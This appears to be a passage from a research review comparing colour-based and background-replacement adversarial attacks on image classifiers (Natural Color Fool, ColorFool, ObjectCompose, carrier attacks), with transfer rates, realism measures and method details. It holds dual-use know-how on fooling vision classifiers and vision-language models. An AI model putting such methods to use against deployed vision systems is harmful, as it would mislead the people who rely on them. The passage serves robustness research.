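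The hardened target is a weaker excuse for flaws in NCF's images than in those of the HSV shift, which stops at its first success. NCF draws from the same library and completes the same search against any classifier, so its images would probably look similar with an ordinary target. Hardening the ResNet50 also did little to stop NCF, which fooled it on 92.2% of images, compared with 30.8% for cAdv and even fewer for the HSV shift.

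NCF had the best automatic score in that study partly because of its low Fréchet distance from the originals, a measure closely related to FID. Its distance was 147, and the next lowest was 548. The number of images may have helped, since this distance tends to be smaller for larger sets. NCF had about 2,700 successful images, while the attack with the largest distance had 241.

Among the NCF images, realism was almost unrelated to transfer. Fazlija and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between an image's average rating and the number of other classifiers it fooled. An attacker could therefore discard the oddest-looking images without making the rest less likely to transfer, at least in this dataset, where nearly all the images looked modified.

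### The criticism of ColorFool

Yuan and colleagues object that ColorFool's choice of sensitive classes depends largely on its developers' intuition, which varies from person to person. They add that colour attacks of this kind transfer less well to other models because they restrict their changes.

The first criticism is mostly fair. The ColorFool abstract describes its colour ranges as "perceived as natural by humans", but Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test this on people. NCF's library at least records colours that real objects had, but it cannot show which colours people would accept. NCF also relies on untested choices, such as weighting each class by its area, when people may care much more about a small face than about a large wall.

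The second criticism doesn't fit the evidence. Removing ColorFool's region rules raised its transfer by only about one point, whereas NCF's average lead is nearly 27 points. ColorFool's average transfer rate in the NCF experiments also varied with the seen classifier (24.5% from ResNet18 and 29.8% from Inception-v3, both calculated), although its rules stayed the same. Inception-v3 was the harder of the two to fool, and Agarla and Cavallaro's results show the same pattern.

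A fairer comparison would let ColorFool finish all its trials and keep the image that the seen classifier gets most wrong, as NCF does. If its transfer rate then rose close to NCF's, the original gap would be due mainly to ColorFool stopping early rather than to its choice of protected regions.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have found lower transfer rates for NCF, though with different classifiers and photographs. *NatADiff* (2025), which presents a diffusion-based attack, tested NCF with three seen classifiers. NCF succeeded on 74.8%, 66.7% and 50.6% of images on the seen classifier, and it transferred to eight others at average rates of 30.0%, 25.6% and 17.1% (calculated). The paper suggests that NCF transfers less well because it can change only the colour distribution of an existing photograph, while a diffusion model can generate any image that fools the classifier.

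*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports an average transfer rate of 39.6% for Natural Color Fool across four classifiers, the highest among attacks that alter only one property of an image, such as colour or texture. Two versions of the paper's own diffusion attack scored about 30 and 42 percentage points higher.

*TRAIL* (2025) compares its attack with ColorFool and NCF, but treats DiffAttack, a diffusion-based method, as the previous best. All three papers promote a new attack, so their rankings are not neutral, but in all of them NCF no longer leads on transfer. NCF is still a common baseline, for instance in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026).

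Fazlija and colleagues, who have no attack of their own to promote, found that NCF transferred poorly to transformers. Images crafted against the hardened network raised an ordinary ResNet50's error rate from 1.1% to 34.4%, but raised those of three transformers from about 1% to only 8.4%, 8.6% and 15.3%. cAdv's images raised the transformers' error rates slightly more, to 11.9%, 12.6% and 20.8%, but cAdv had succeeded on far fewer photographs, which may have been the easier ones. The researchers had picked photographs that the hardened network labelled correctly with high confidence, so the error rates would probably be higher on an ordinary collection.

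NCF is much less useful to an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) tested this with ViT-B, a vision transformer, as the seen classifier. NCF produced the chosen label on 0.90% of images, compared with 81.41% for DiffAttack. On unseen classifiers, NCF's rate was at most 0.13%. The attacker has only nine numbers to adjust after choosing a palette, which is enough to push an image away from its correct label but gives little control over which wrong label it gets. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to hide where a holiday photograph was taken.

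## ObjectCompose: changing the background and keeping the object

An attacker can leave the labelled object alone and replace everything around it. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) does this with an image generator. ColorFool instead recolours the photograph, protecting people and limiting the colours of plants, water and sky, whatever the labelled object is. Malik and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much classifiers depend on backgrounds, so most of their new backgrounds are not adversarial. This makes it possible to separate the effect of a new background from that of an attack.

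### Masking the object and filling in the rest

ObjectCompose gives the photograph and its correct label to FastSAM, a faster variant of Segment Anything, which returns a mask of the object. A second model, BLIP-2, writes a caption for the scene.

FastSAM could not outline every object accurately. Malik and colleagues began with 30,000 ImageNet photographs that a group of seven classifiers labelled with high accuracy. They removed pictures with no clear boundary between object and background, such as a mountain tent with the mountain behind it, which left 15,000. They then kept the 5,505 with the best masks. The results therefore apply to photographs in which the object is easy to separate from the background, which may not be true of everyday photographs.

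A diffusion model then fills in the background. Such a model learns from images with random noise added:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$x$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. The model learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, here in 20 steps. Inpainting fills in only the part of an image that a mask marks. For this, the model also receives the original photograph and the mask, so it can fit the new background around the object.

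A text prompt controls what appears. At each step, the model predicts the noise once without the prompt ($\epsilon_0$) and once with it ($\epsilon_p$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + 7.5\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0)$$

If the two predictions for one value are 0.2 and 0.3, the model uses 0.95.

### Ordinary and adversarial backgrounds

The ordinary backgrounds differ only in their prompts, which contain the class name, the BLIP-2 caption, a colour or a texture. One of the four colour prompts is "This is a picture of a vivid red background". These prompts replace the old background rather than recolour it. No classifier guides the generation, but Malik and colleagues' main results use only the one colour prompt and one texture prompt that lowered accuracy most.

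The adversarial background starts from the BLIP-2 caption. Partway through the noise removal, the attacker starts adjusting the unfinished image and the text embedding, which represents the caption inside the model. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker finishes the picture, measures ResNet50's error on it, and uses gradients to change the unfinished image and the embedding so that the error rises. The final embedding may not correspond to any caption a person could write. This is a white-box attack on ResNet50, with no norm limit.

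### Accuracy with each background

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 of the photographs. The second column averages the other six classifiers in the group, two convolutional networks and four transformers. CLIP and EVA-CLIP are vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels. Each of their columns averages seven versions.

| Background | ResNet50 (seen) | Six unseen classifiers (calculated) | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
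|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 97.6% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Class name | 96.7% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Caption | 93.9% | 90.6% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Colour | 88.2% | 82.6% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Texture | 85.5% | 80.9% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial | 2.0% | 24.9% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The caption background is the best control for the adversarial one, because both start from the same caption. On ResNet50, the new background lowers accuracy by 4.6 points and the optimisation lowers it by another 91.9. On the unseen classifiers, the drops are 7.0 and 65.7 points, so optimisation accounts for about 90% of the total. The 7.0 points may exaggerate the harm from a new background, since the researchers had selected photographs that these same classifiers got right, and almost any change would then lower the score.

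When the attacker adjusted only the unfinished image, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 1.6%, but the unseen classifiers still averaged 40.6%. They averaged 40.2% when the attacker adjusted only the text embedding (both averages are calculated). Adjusting the image and the embedding together lowered their average to 24.9%.

The attack was less effective on a second dataset, drawn from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The researchers optimised the adversarial backgrounds against an ImageNet classifier and tested them on classifiers trained on COCO's labels. Average accuracy was 87.2% on the original images, 85.7% with caption backgrounds, 64.0% with textures and 58.7% with adversarial backgrounds, so optimisation lowered accuracy by only about five points more than ordinary textures did.

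Training on small bounded noise gave little protection. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4 steps fell from 83.2% on the original images to 53.2% with colour backgrounds and 18.1% with adversarial ones. The ordinary ResNet50 scored 88.2% with colour backgrounds, so the network trained on noise was much less robust to them.

### Vision-language models

The adversarial backgrounds also work on vision-language models, but less well. CLIP's accuracy was 38.6 points lower than with the caption backgrounds, and EVA-CLIP's was 19.8 points lower. The attacker didn't optimise against either model, and an attack aimed directly at EVA-CLIP would probably lower its accuracy further. Large training sets seem to help models resist the attack, as they did for DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. After further training on ImageNet, the largest version of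 DINOv2 still had 84.5% accuracy on the adversarial images.

CLIP did better with class-name backgrounds than with the originals. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. The new backgrounds may also indicate the class. When they blanked out the object in the full set of photographs, CLIP still chose the right class for 34.6% of the class-name backgrounds, against 20.1% of the originals. The figure for caption backgrounds was 24.6%, which is closer to the originals and another reason to use them as the control.

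The researchers also had BLIP-2 describe the altered pictures. The similarity between these descriptions and those of the original photographs was 0.84 when the background followed the caption and 0.62 when it was adversarial. The lower score is weak evidence of failure, because a correct description should change when the background does.

CLIP, EVA-CLIP and BLIP-2 all date from 2023 or earlier, so these results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. Newer attacks on vision-language models often have a different aim. *VIP* (2025) and *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) are both designed to hide an object from the model. Both mark the object with boxes instead of a segmentation mask, so they do not show what an accurate outline would add.

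### Whether the object stays the same

The object's pixels can change even when a mask marks them to be kept, because Stable Diffusion, the generator in ObjectCompose, works on a compressed copy of the image and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to its image-generation software, models trained specially for inpainting are more likely to alter the area they are supposed to keep. Using the mask to paste the original object back at the end restores its pixels exactly, but can make the join look less natural.

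The published ObjectCompose algorithm ends with the decoded picture and does not paste the original object back into it. This matters most for the adversarial version, because the classifier's error depends on the whole picture, so the optimisation could exploit small changes inside the object as well as the new background. Pasting the object back and classifying the images again would show how much of the attack's success depends on those changes.

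Malik and colleagues tested whether a rival method, LANCE, distorted the objects in its images. LANCE edits the whole image to match a reworded caption and uses no mask. With the background blanked out, the seven classifiers averaged 84.4% accuracy on the original objects and 71.6% on LANCE's versions, so some of LANCE's effect on accuracy came from distorted objects. They do not report the same test for ObjectCompose's images, where it would be just as useful.

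ObjectCompose ran FastSAM again on the new images and compared the masks with the old ones. Overlap is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. It was at least 0.8 for 91% of images with texture backgrounds, 77% with adversarial ones and 70% with caption ones. A low overlap could mean that the object had changed shape, that the generator had added a second one, or that FastSAM had made a mistake. A high overlap shows that the object kept its outline, but not whether the pixels inside it changed.

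### A safe label and an implausible scene

If the object really is unchanged, the original label is easier to defend than it is after a colour attack. ImageNet has separate classes for red, grey and Arctic foxes. If a colour attack turns a red fox grey, the image may look natural, but a classifier that predicts "grey fox" is arguably correct. Moving the red fox to a car park doesn't change its fur, shape or size in the frame.

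The argument fails if the new background contains another object from the list, since the picture then has two defensible labels. Malik and colleagues looked for this problem by adding a description of the background to the written labels. On the colour backgrounds, one EVA-CLIP model's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.0%, compared with 95.8% on the original images. They conclude that stray objects caused little of the loss. For the adversarial backgrounds, their evidence is a visual inspection of some misclassified images.

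A correct label also doesn't make the scene believable. A fox on a plain red backdrop is still a fox, but the image doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. Fazlija and colleagues use a definition that treats keeping the label and looking unmodified as separate conditions, and ObjectCompose is designed to meet only the first. Its developers report no human ratings, but they do report FID, on which lower scores mean closer to real ImageNet photographs. FID rises from 31 for caption backgrounds to 68 for adversarial ones, so the optimisation probably makes the scenes stranger.

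A good image generator does not solve this problem by itself. Six attacks failed the human test by Fazlija and colleagues, and three of them used diffusion models. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, consistently flagged images from four of the six as modified. ObjectCompose was not among the six, but a model could check its images in the same way.

### Light, shadows and edges

The unchanged object keeps the lighting of the old scene. A dog photographed on a lawn at noon has bright fur on its back, dark fur underneath and perhaps a green tinge from the grass. If the new background is a snowfield at dusk, all three are wrong. Correcting them would require changing the dog's pixels, which would weaken the guarantee about its label. Researchers who work on inserting objects into pictures treat matching the object to its new scene as a separate problem. *IMPRINT* (Song, 2024), for example, first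 learns to preserve an object's identity and then, in a separate stage, to blend the object into its surroundings.

Shadows cause the opposite difficulty, because they lie outside the object mask. The generator erases the dog's old shadow with the rest of the lawn and must produce a new one that fits both the dog and the snow. Without it, the dog seems to float. Inpainting models get little training in this because, as *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation Using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, they are trained to fill in missing parts of an image, not to place an object in a scene.

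This may also be why small objects sometimes grew in ObjectCompose. The generator could extend the object into the space around it when given only a class name. Descriptive captions partly prevented this, and Malik and colleagues also favoured photographs in which the object covers a large area. Textured backgrounds also camouflaged the object, so the researchers enlarged the mask slightly, by 6 pixels in their example, to keep the outline clear. The larger mask keeps a rim of the old background, which could leave the dog with a thin green border against the snow.

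### Adding a second object

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues outline the main subject with a segmentation model, SAM3, to protect it, and generate a background that contains a second, less prominent object, the carrier, as a decoy. They then use a diffusion model and ResNet50's gradients to push the picture towards a specific wrong label.

The mask decides where the carrier goes, but in two of the three versions the attack may still alter the whole picture. The carrier helps because the attack scales its gradient to a fixed total size. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the parts of the gradient for the subject, the carrier and the rest, the subject's share of each change is

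$$\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g_S\rVert^2+\lVert g_C\rVert^2+\lVert g_R\rVert^2}}$$

With a gradient of 3 for the subject, 4 for the rest and no carrier, the subject's share is 3/5, or 60%. Adding a carrier with a gradient of 12 reduces it to 3/13, or 23%. This assumes that the carrier doesn't change the other two gradients, but a real change of background might.

The measurements support the idea. Jiang and colleagues ran a strong attack on 600 pairs of a subject and a target label, and it succeeded every time, with or without a carrier. The subject's similarity to its unattacked version, where 1 is identical, was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.98 with a carrier in an inpainted background.

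The gains in transfer are less convincing. Unseen classifiers ranked the target label in their top five for 2.2% of images without a carrier and 3.0% of images with an inpainted carrier from another class. The figure rose to 52.1% only when the carrier belonged to the target class. If the target is "African elephant" and there is an elephant behind the toy robot, a classifier that lists "African elephant" is partly right. ResNet50 already ranked the target in its top five for 278 of these 600 pictures before the attack.

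The third version restores the subject, in the model's compressed form, after every step. With a carrier from another class, it reached the target label on 29.7% of images, compared with 95.0% for the version that inpaints first and then attacks the whole picture. The two versions also schedule the attack differently, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. But much of the higher success rate seems to have depended on being free to alter the subject, which is a reason to run the paste-back test on ObjectCompose.

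Jiang and colleagues also asked three people per image to pick the main subject from four labels, including the attack's target. The majority chose the true subject for 5,398 of 5,400 images. This is strong evidence that people would still give the images their original labels, but the researchers did not ask whether the scenes looked real.
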